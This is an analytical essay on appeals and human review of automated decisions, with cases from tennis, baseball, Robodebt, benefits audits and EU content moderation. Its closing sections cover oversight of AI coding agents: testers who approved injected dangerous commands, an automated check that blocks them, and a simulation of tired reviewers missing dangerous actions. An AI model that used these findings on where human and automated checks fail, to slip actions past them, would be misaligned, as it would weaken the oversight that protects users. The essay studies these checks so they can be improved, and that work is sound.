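The last argument is that a human should remain responsible for the call, but in practice the challenge system moves some of that responsibility to the players. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* points out that a bad call becomes the team's fault if it has wasted its challenges. MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation because it would end the scrutiny of their every call. Shifting responsibility to claimants in a benefits office would do harm, because the agency could blame them for any mistake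 they failed to appeal.

Most of these reasons apply only to games. Many of a benefits agency's decisions have no agreed right answer, which gives it a different reason to stop short of full automation.

### Tennis after the challenge

Tennis has mostly moved to full automation. A live version of Hawk-Eye, which needs neither line judges nor challenges, arrived in 2017 and spread faster when the pandemic limited the number of people on court. The men's tour planned to use live calling in all its matches by 2025, and Wimbledon adopted it that year. At the US Open, a recorded voice now calls "out" in place of nine line judges, according to SUPER.TENNIS's *Nobody Shouts OUT Anymore*. In 2026 the tournament added red lights to the net posts in its two main stadiums to signal faults and "out" calls (Dickson, 2026, *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*).

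Players lost the right to challenge calls in the process, since a review would only consult the same cameras. At a clay-court tournament in Madrid in April 2025, Alexander Zverev doubted a call and photographed the ball's mark with his phone. The umpire gave him a warning, and the call stood.

In March 2026 the French Open was the only one of the four major tournaments still using human line judges. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark, and a player who doubts a call can ask the chair umpire to inspect the mark. Some tournaments also offer video review of the chair umpire's other decisions, such as whether a ball bounced twice. The US Open introduced this in 2023 and allowed each player three unsuccessful requests per set.

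Wimbledon's first year of live calling showed what can go wrong when players cannot challenge a call. On July 6, 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Sonay Kartal at 4–4 in the first set and needed one more point to win the game. Television replays showed that Kartal's next shot was clearly long, but the system did not call it out. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, learned that the system had not tracked the ball, and ordered the point replayed. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

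The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, found that operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court. The tracking stayed off for one game and missed three calls. Helwerth made two of those calls without knowing the system was off. The club then removed the operators' ability to switch the tracking off by hand.

Live calling announces only balls that are out, so a system that is switched off sounds the same as one that judges every ball to be in. Under the tournament's rules, the umpire makes the call when the system fails, or orders a replay if unable to decide. That safeguard works only if the umpire knows about the failure. Software that stops benefits can also fail without any warning, for example if it treats a missing wage file as proof that someone has no income. Claimants need a person who can check whether the system was working.

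### Green's case against human oversight

Many laws deal with such failures by requiring a human somewhere in the process, as European law does for some credit decisions. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

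Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and often override it in the wrong cases. Second, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software. An agency can adopt a poor system on the grounds that an official will check it, then blame the official when it goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the software at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both claims to public review before they start.

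People do sometimes catch the software's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information about the family.

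In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges. This supports Green's doubts about the value of the software more than his doubts about the humans.

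Crootof, Kaminski and Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), arguing that besides correcting errors, a human can explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. Green's evidence about missed errors does not show that humans fail at these other jobs. But his second objection is then stronger, because a sympathetic official who cannot spot mistakes may make a bad system easier to accept.

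Appeals also differ from the routine oversight that Green mainly criticises. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has to find errors without help, while an appeal reviewer has an objection to consider and often a new document. A claimant who writes "that car loan is not mine" has already done the hardest part of the review by identifying the suspected error. The reviewer loses this advantage if the claimant received no explanation and can write only "I think this is wrong".

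### Experiments with wrong advice

Recent experiments mostly find that people follow flawed advice too readily. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received recommendations from a fair system and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow them.

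Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose job candidates to interview. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants selected equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates in up to 90% of cases.

Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Half received sound advice throughout, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 73.3%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the doctors' scores on those cases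 by about 23 percentage points.

The effort of correcting a mistake can also affect how far reviewers defer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply the correct answer when they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

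People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. An agency therefore cannot make its internal review independent just by having an official make the first decision, because the reviewer may defer to a colleague instead.

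None of these experiments included a claimant who disputed the result, so they may overstate how often an appeal reviewer would follow the software. They are a better guide to appeals that contain no specific objection.

### What makes a review independent

A reviewer needs the authority to reverse a decision and must be able to use it without penalty. Britain's benefits department once had a performance measure that called for reviewers to uphold 80% of original decisions at mandatory reconsideration. They upheld 87.5% in 2016–17, and the department later dropped the measure. Unequal paperwork can have the same effect. If reversing a decision requires a two-page justification and upholding it takes one click, the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that more errors will go uncorrected. An agency can require the same written reasons for upholding a decision as for reversing it.

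The reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not have. A reviewer who reads only the file the software used can catch a calculation mistake, but will probably miss a wrong entry that looks plausible. The reviewer should be able to telephone the claimant, ask an employer for records and accept a late medical report. An explanation of the software's reasoning is a poor substitute for this evidence. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that helps a claimant who knows the facts can still mislead a reviewer who has only the file.

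New evidence is useful only if the reviewer has time to read it. A reviewer who must close 30 cases in a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each. If the original file takes ten minutes to read, the reviewer has four minutes to read the claimant's letter and the medical report and make a decision. An ABS review takes 15 seconds because the system compares a single measurement with a fixed zone.

Finally, reviewers should reach their own view before they see the software's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this arrangement among others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Lee and colleagues report that designs that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance compared with designs that simply explained the AI's answer. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so an agency should not judge the procedure by its popularity with staff.

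The software's decision is harder to hide from a reviewer in an appeal than in an experiment. Claimants rarely appeal when they have won, so the reviewer already knows that the software rejected the claim. The agency can still hide the software's score and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. It can also mix in files from successful claims, so that the reviewer can't infer the result from receiving a file.

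The agency can also use such a mixed pile to test the reviewers. If it adds 50 refusals it knows to be wrong and the reviewers reverse 30, a challenge to a wrong decision succeeds about 60% of the time. This is the second of the two chances that make up the correction share. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the agency should take them from past mistakes instead of inventing them.

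## Using appeals to improve later decisions

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but if the people responsible for it learn from the reversal, they can also prevent errors that nobody would have appealed. Tennis and baseball officials changed their calls once players could challenge them. Australia's welfare department, by contrast, lost hundreds of appeals over an unlawful debt scheme and kept running it.

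### Tennis officials called more close balls in

Some tournaments used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before they let players challenge calls. Almog and colleagues compared officials' line calls in 109 matches from seven of these tournaments, played without challenges, with calls in the 589 matches played with challenges. They adjusted for each ball's speed and distance from the line, the score, and the round and level of the tournament.

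With review, officials became more inclined to call the closest balls in. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line. That share was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. Among balls that landed less than 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called "out" was 4.1 percentage points lower with review.

Officials' overall accuracy did not measurably worsen once a machine could correct them, though this could have made them less careful. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. For the closest serves, however, their error rate was 7.3 percentage points higher with review.

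These reactions affect how much good a review system does. In the raw counts, officials made 13.9 mistakes per 100 calls near the line without review and 12.5 with it, before any challenges. Challenges then reduced the 12.5 to 9.0. If officials had kept making the same mistakes, and players had corrected the same shares of them, the final figure would have been 10.2. But the reaction would reduce the value of review if leaving a mistaken "in" call uncorrected did more than about four times as much harm as leaving a mistaken "out" call, because the extra "in" mistakes would then outweigh the improvement.

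Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding mistaken "out" calls because reversing one leaves the umpire with an awkward choice between replaying the point and awarding it. Officials who only wanted fewer reversals would have had reason to call more close balls out, since players got a larger share of mistaken "in" calls corrected. Within matches, officials were more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely to after it reversed an "in" call. The reaction to a reversed "out" call was stronger, by about 9 percentage points per reversal.

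But officials may also have learned from reviews shown on the big screen that they had been calling too many balls out. Of the balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, they called 43% in without review and 49% in with review. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether this change came from learning or embarrassment.

The evidence for the shift also has weaknesses. Tournaments were not randomly assigned to have review, and nearly all those without it were earlier. The data do not identify the officials, although a leading official of the time said that their training, instructions and selection had not changed substantially. With only seven tournaments for comparison, the 4.1-point fall could easily be chance, and the evidence for the 8.6-point rise is borderline. The contrast between the two sides of the line is more convincing. Errors just outside it rose by 14.5 points relative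 to errors up to 40 mm inside it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and could again have been chance.

### Baseball umpires moved their strike zone

An umpire who calls strikes on pitches two inches off the plate can improve by moving the boundary of their strike zone inwards, or by judging more reliably which side of it a pitch was on. Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of improvement, using 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. They projected the trends of the first 11 seasons to 2026 and compared the projection with umpires' actual calls that year.

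The boundary between called strikes and balls moved towards the automated zone by more than the trend predicted, especially at the bottom and on the side of the plate away from the batter. Umpires did not become sharper than the trend predicted. The share of pitches just outside the zone that they called strikes was 33% to 50% lower than the 2015–2025 average, depending on the type of pitch. For ordinary fastballs, it fell from 41.9% to 25.0%. The share of pitches just inside the zone that they called balls hardly changed for most types but rose by 36% for changeups, slow pitches meant to look like fastballs.

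The season's figures can't show how much of this was a reaction to challenges, because baseball changed the definition of the zone in the same year. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone, so some of the older "errors" were calls that nobody considered wrong at the time. The MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, which used data obtained from the league, showed that the proposed zone was lower at the top and higher at the bottom for many batters. Umpires would have had reason to change their calls to match it even if nobody could challenge them. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but the new zone and the challenges applied to every umpire from the same time, so there was no comparison group.

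In the same study, after ABS changed a single call from ball to strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone for the rest of the game, mainly at the edge where the pitch had crossed. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, though that could have been chance. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. Umpires may therefore have been making temporary corrections more than learning a new zone.

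An umpire may also react to which team can challenge. If the fielding team still has challenges and the batting team has none, only a wrongly called ball can be overturned, so an umpire who wants to avoid a reversal has reason to call a doubtful pitch a strike. Almog and colleagues report that *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), a working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, found that uneven challenge pressure can shift umpires' decisions within a game.

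A tally by the fan site Razzball shows little sign of this. Umpires initially got 17.3% of borderline calls wrong against teams with two challenges left, 17.2% with one and 18.1% with none. But the tally has no controls and doesn't account for how many challenges the other team had, so including games in which neither team could challenge may hide an effect in games where one team had more challenges left than the other.

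### Software does not react to being reversed

A benefits caseworker might behave like a tennis official. If only refusals can be overturned, the caseworker can avoid an embarrassing reversal by approving doubtful claims. The reaction may be weaker than in tennis, because a caseworker can more easily believe that the reviewer was wrong. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best where review is highly accurate.

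A program does not react to a reversal this way. It keeps applying the same rule until someone rewrites the rule or retrains the model. For that to happen, a reviewer has to record why the decision was wrong, and the explanation has to reach someone with the authority to change the software. In many agencies the appeals office and the software team are separate, and a contractor may own the code.

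An umpire's adjustment may fade by the next game, but once a programmer corrects a formula, the program will use the corrected version for every later claimant.

### Retraining on appealed cases

If the software is a model trained on past decisions, adding appeal results to its training data can make it worse. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 claims in a city and 200 of 1,000 in the countryside, and the reviewers who hear appeals make no mistakes. The city has a free advice centre, which helps people with good cases and tells most of the others not to appeal.

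| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 100 | 10 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 50 | 30 |
| True share of refusals that were wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share wrong among appealed cases | 67% | 25% |
| Share wrong if every unappealed refusal counts as correct | 10% | 1% |

If the agency retrains the model only on the 190 appealed cases, its predictions will reflect the effect of the advice centre and nothing about eligibility. It will rate a refused claimant in the city as probably eligible and one in the countryside as probably not. If the model then approves anyone it rates as more likely than not to be eligible, and has no other information that separates these people, it will approve all 1,000 claimants in the city, 800 of them wrongly, and still refuse the 200 eligible people in the countryside.

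Adding the unappealed cases and labelling them all correct doesn't solve the problem, because city refusals then look ten times as likely to be wrong as rural ones, even though the true rates are equal. Leaving addresses out of the data may not help either, because the model can pick up the same pattern from anything else that distinguishes people who appeal, such as their education or type of work.

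Appeals are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. If reviewers notice that 80 of the 110 successful appeals involved software that read weekly pay as monthly pay, a programmer can fix the conversion for everyone, even though most of the people who reported the fault lived in the city.

### Robodebt

In Australia, the appeals identified the fault but the government did not fix it. In mid-2015 the government launched a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find and recover overpaid benefits. The software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain the difference, which often meant finding payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the software divided the annual figure evenly among the year's fortnights and calculated a debt as if they had earned that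 average throughout.

This *income averaging* has the same flaw as Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, because many people on benefits work irregularly. Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year, and has no work in the other 13, when they correctly receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Averaged over the year, the student's earnings are $800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, someone earning $800 should receive only $150. The software therefore calculates that the student was overpaid by $350 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $4,550, when the student actually owes nothing.

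The scheme affected 433,000 people, and the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging would not be lawful.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Its members began questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016, according to a speech by Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for decades, issued the first of several rulings that the department had not proved a debt by averaging. The Canberra Times reported that a royal commission later counted 431 tribunal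 decisions that did not accept averaging as sufficient evidence and 114 that did.

The people who won these cases no longer owed the disputed debts, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. At this first level the tribunal sat in private, did not publish its rulings, and could not bind the department in other cases. The department did not use its right to appeal to the tribunal's second level, where the cases would have become public, or from there to the Federal Court, which could have settled the law for everyone. The commission found that the department had "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", and that keeping them out of public view had shielded the government from bad publicity.

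The manager of the department's appeals branch, Ms Bundy, told the commission that she had not read one of the key rulings. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily reported. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, on top of their other work. She also agreed that the department should have appealed if it disagreed with the rulings. A colleague had warned in an email that leaving such a ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box", according to another report in The New Daily.

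The department had a financial reason to accept these defeats quietly, whether or not anyone considered it. The government recovered an average of about $2,000 from each person, so giving up 431 debts of that size would have cost it less than $1 million, whereas losing a single case in the Federal Court would have put the whole $750 million at risk.

The question reached a court only when people sued. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, did so in early 2019 with the help of a legal aid organisation, but the department wiped her debt before a judge could decide whether it was lawful. The same organisation then backed Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had already taken. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the scheme's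 victims in 2020, according to The New Daily, and to pay another $475 million in 2025.

In the preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement. A sealed chapter recommended that the police, the anti-corruption commission and other bodies investigate particular people. The government released the chapter only in 2026, after those investigations had ended (Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, 2026).

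### Publishing rulings and making someone read them

If the tribunal had published Carney's ruling in March 2017, other claimants' advisers could have cited it in later appeals, and journalists could have counted the rulings against the department. Publication would not have forced the department to obey, but the department would have found it much harder to lose hundreds of similar cases without outsiders noticing. The tribunal can remove identifying details to protect claimants.

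The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that involve significant points of law or affect policy, and setting up a system to bring them to the attention of senior government lawyers. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 must publish rulings of this kind. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern the public service's use of automated decisions.

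The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* advises every agency whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn from its rulings. With 13,000 rulings a year, an agency needs a way to find the important ones. Reviewers could record which rule each decision relied on and, if they reversed it, choose the reason from a short list. One person could then see from a monthly count, without reading every ruling, whether most reversals involved income averaging, for example.

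### Reopening similar cases

A duty to reopen similar cases extends the benefit of a successful appeal to people who did not appeal. The imaginary Agency A from earlier made 1,000 wrong decisions and corrected 50 on appeal, a correction share of 5%. Suppose 600 of the wrong decisions came from one faulty rule, and 30 of the successful appeals involved it. If the agency reopens every decision made under that rule and corrects the errors, it will have corrected 620 wrong decisions, or 62%, without any extra appeals.

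Software makes this duty easier because it applies a rule the same way each time and can record each use. The agency can search for every affected decision, whereas staff looking for a mistake that caseworkers made by hand might have to read each file. Some reopened cases will still need individual attention. Michigan's review of its fraud findings, for example, involved asking employers for weekly wage figures.

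Britain reopens some cases after court rulings, but the law limits what people can get back. In December 2017 the High Court struck down a rule that limited disability payments for people who could not travel alone because of psychological distress. The benefits department accepted the ruling and said it would review about 1.6 million claims to find people who were owed money. However, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents other claimants from using a ruling that the department has misread the law to claim money for the period before that ruling. This protects the public budget from large bills for past mistakes, but it also means that a department may have to repay less the longer it can delay a binding ruling.

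A better policy would require the agency to reopen cases decided since it first applied the faulty rule. The agency should contact the people affected itself and, where its records already prove the mistake, pay them without asking for a new claim. If people have to apply, many of those who didn't appeal the first time won't apply either.

### A trigger that halts a rule

Publication and reopening still depend on an official accepting that a rule is wrong. A trigger would instead suspend a rule automatically after a set number of reversals. The agency would have to stop making decisions under the rule, and stop collecting money based on earlier ones, until someone outside the responsible team had examined the rule.

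The threshold for suspending a rule has to allow for chance. If 20 people a month appeal against decisions made under a rule, and reviewers normally reverse 20% of the decisions they review, the agency should expect four reversals a month. If it suspends the rule after ten reversals in a month, a sound rule will be suspended by chance only about once in 32 years. A faulty rule with a 60% reversal rate has an 87% chance of being suspended in the first month. An agency with 100 such rules would still suspend a sound one about every four months, which is tolerable if the check takes days and the main harm is a short delay in collecting debts.

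The Robodebt commission counted tribunal decisions on averaging, and 79% of them did not accept the method. Almost any 20 of the counted decisions would have set off this trigger, and the department would have had to defend averaging or abandon it long before the Federal Court case.

An agency could avoid the trigger by giving in to claimants just before their hearings, much as the department wiped Masterton's debt. Such concessions should therefore count as reversals, unless the claimant supplied new evidence that explains the change. The trigger would also miss a faulty rule that only two people a month appeal against, because the monthly count would never reach ten. The agency should therefore also keep a running total over a longer period, although no threshold will help if nobody appeals.

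## Covering the decisions nobody appeals

Some wrong decisions never lead to an appeal because nobody who could appeal has a reason to. When a loan or benefit is wrongly approved, usually only the person who gained from it hears about the decision, so there is no opponent to challenge it as there is in baseball. Child support is closer to sport, because a mistake in one parent's favour costs the other parent, who can appeal.

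### Errors that appeals cannot reach

During the pandemic in 2020, exam authorities in several countries replaced final exams with grades predicted with the help of a statistical model. If such a model favours wealthier schools, appeals can raise some of the grades that are too low, but they leave the inflated ones in place, as Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues.

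A decision can also harm someone who took no part in it. If a lender approves an identity thief's application, the victim gets no letter about the decision. If child-welfare software wrongly rates a family as low-risk, the child has no way to object to the rating, and the family has no reason to.

Other people never learn that there was a decision. If an advertising system doesn't show someone a job advert, they can't contest that decision, because they don't know the advert existed.

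Finally, an error may be too small for anyone to bother appealing. Suppose a bank's software overcharges 200,000 customers by $4 each. If a complaint takes $15 worth of time, it isn't worth making even for a customer who is certain to win, and the bank keeps $800,000. A class action can solve this by combining the customers' claims in one lawsuit. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions deserve particular attention in AI policy because AI lets companies act on so many people at once.

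### What appeals correct out of a million decisions

Suppose an agency's software makes one million decisions a year. It gets 5% of them wrong, and 60% of those mistakes harm the person concerned. One in ten of the people harmed appeals, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions (5%) | 50,000 |
| Wrong decisions that harm the person (60%) | 30,000 |
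| Harmful mistakes that people appeal (10%) | 3,000 |
| Harmful mistakes that reviewers reverse (80%) | 2,400 |

The correction share is 2,400 out of 50,000 mistakes, or 4.8%. It could not rise above 60% even if everyone harmed appealed and the reviewers caught every error, because the other 20,000 mistakes were in the person's favour.

More appeals also need more staff. If people appeal against 3,000 correct refusals as well, the reviewers have 6,000 cases. At one hour per case and 1,600 working hours a year, the agency needs four reviewers. If all 30,000 people harmed appealed, along with 30,000 whose refusals were correct, it would need 38. Checking every decision by hand would take 625 reviewers and leave the agency little reason to use the software.

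### Three ways to spend 2,000 reviews

Suppose the agency can carry out 2,000 extra reviews, each thorough enough to catch any error. It could use them for more appeals, for a random sample of all decisions, or for the cases in which the software's confidence scores were lowest.

Half of the decisions people already appeal are wrong. The table uses the same assumed error rate for the new appeals, and 30% for the cases with the lowest confidence scores. That 30% would be close to 50% if the software's confidence scores were perfectly accurate, because these cases are nearly coin tosses.

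| | More appeals | Random sample | Least-sure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Errors against the person | 1,000 | 60 | 360 |
| Errors in the person's favour | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| Correction share afterwards | 6.8% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Estimate of the overall error rate | None | About 4% to 6% | None |

Reviewing appeals uncovers the most errors because the people affected have already picked out the suspicious cases. But to review 2,000 more appeals, the agency must first persuade more people to appeal, unless it has a backlog. It could do this by funding free advice, for example, but those people may have weaker cases.

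Reviewing the cases with the lowest confidence scores doesn't depend on anyone appealing, and it finds errors in both directions, but it misses errors in decisions with high scores. For example, the applicant with someone else's car loan on file appeared to be well over the lender's debt limit, so the software would not have marked the case as doubtful. Michigan's fraud program followed fixed rules, so it had no confidence scores to sort by.

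The random sample finds few errors, but it is the only one of the three that can be used to estimate the total number. If 100 of the 2,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 4% to 6%, or 40,000 to 60,000 wrong decisions a year. The agency knows that appeals corrected 2,400, so it can estimate its correction share at 4% to 6%. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 2,000 reviews would give nearly the same precision for ten million decisions. Halving the width of the interval would take 8,000 reviews.

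A random sample can also expose a common fault. If one misread wage field caused 20,000 of the 50,000 errors, it would account for about 40 of the 100 errors in the sample. The agency would correct 40% of its errors by fixing the fault and reopening the affected cases. Appeals would not reveal a fault that led the software to approve people who didn't qualify, because those people would have no reason to appeal.

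Rare faults are harder to find this way. A fault that affects 100 people in a million has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. Small groups are a problem too, because a district with 2% of the decisions would supply only about 40 cases, and perhaps two errors. The agency can take extra cases from such districts and adjust the total to compensate. It can also choose later cases based on what the first ones show. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that learns which tasks benefit most from human checks. It needed up to 22.7% fewer checks to match the accuracy of dividing them evenly between tasks.

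The US government already requires random audits for food assistance. State staff check a sample of cases every month, federal staff recheck some of them, and a separate sample covers refusals and terminations. For the 2024 fiscal year, the audits put overpayments at 9.3% of benefits and underpayments at 1.7%. Most of the errors by value were therefore overpayments, which recipients had no reason to report.

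### Choosing cases by what a review could change

A 10% chance of a $500 mistake matters more than a 50% chance of a $3 one, so the cases with the most uncertain predictions are not always the ones most worth reviewing. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) therefore tests a score that predicts how a human reviewer would respond to a case and how much that response would improve the decision. It compares this score with simpler rules, including one based only on the model's uncertainty, when people can review between 5% and 50% of cases.

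*To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) studies a system that must decide whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. Each referral is more burdensome when many cases are already waiting. The system gets feedback only on the cases it refers, and only after the expert has finished. If an agency's software learned in this way and referred only doubtful cases, it would get no feedback on its confident mistakes. Referring some cases at random as well would provide that feedback.

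### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

Social media platforms make far more decisions than any benefits agency. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform that removes or hides their posts or suspends their account. Complaining is free, users have at least six months to do it, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Some mistakes in the poster's favour can therefore be challenged by someone else, as an opponent can do in sport, but only if somebody reported the post first.

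In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms rejected an average of about 29 million appeals every six months, or roughly 16,000 for every dispute these bodies reviewed. The comparison is rough because the rejected appeals include those on other platforms.

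Both percentages are overturn rates, not correction shares. The Commission's figures don't give a challenge rate either, because it did not announce how many moderation decisions the platforms made in total.

The platforms' own reports should fill part of the gap. Platforms must publish moderation data at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest, and the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The law also requires platforms to report indicators of how often their automated moderation is wrong. Those error rates would show the correction share only if they came from random samples that included posts the software did not act on.

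### Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An organisation could avoid relying on appeals by having a person approve every decision before it takes effect. Recent evidence on how well this works comes from *AI agents*, programs that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Many prompt the user to approve each action.

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent made by Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which it replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous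 command.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approval to "approval fatigue" from clicking through one request after another. The testers did get worse, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because they approved more than four in five of these commands even early on. They were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify making the automated check the default.

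Many users had already stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about commands. Under the new default, the automated check approves or blocks each action. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

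People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve bigger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound, but users had to read them to know they wanted something else. A benefits official might also do better with one request to approve a rule change than with 500 requests to approve its results.

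Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic research reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Yet they let more actions go ahead without approval, moving towards a system like baseball's, in which a decision stands unless someone objects. This saves their attention for actions that look wrong, but they have to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

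### How many cases to send to a reviewer

If reviewers get tired, sending them more cases can let more errors through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which a person should have checked or blocked. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the minimum after 65 reviews.

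| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy in all three cases is to let the software handle some actions alone, even though it is bad at recognising danger. Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that the rate of decline was not measured in real people. The Claude Code experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but its testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. Sending real reviewers fewer cases would probably help less than in the simulation, unless they also examined each one more carefully.

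An automated check that selects cases for review can overload reviewers too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. If there were also 100 dangerous actions and the check flagged 90 of them, about one alarm in 112 would be real.

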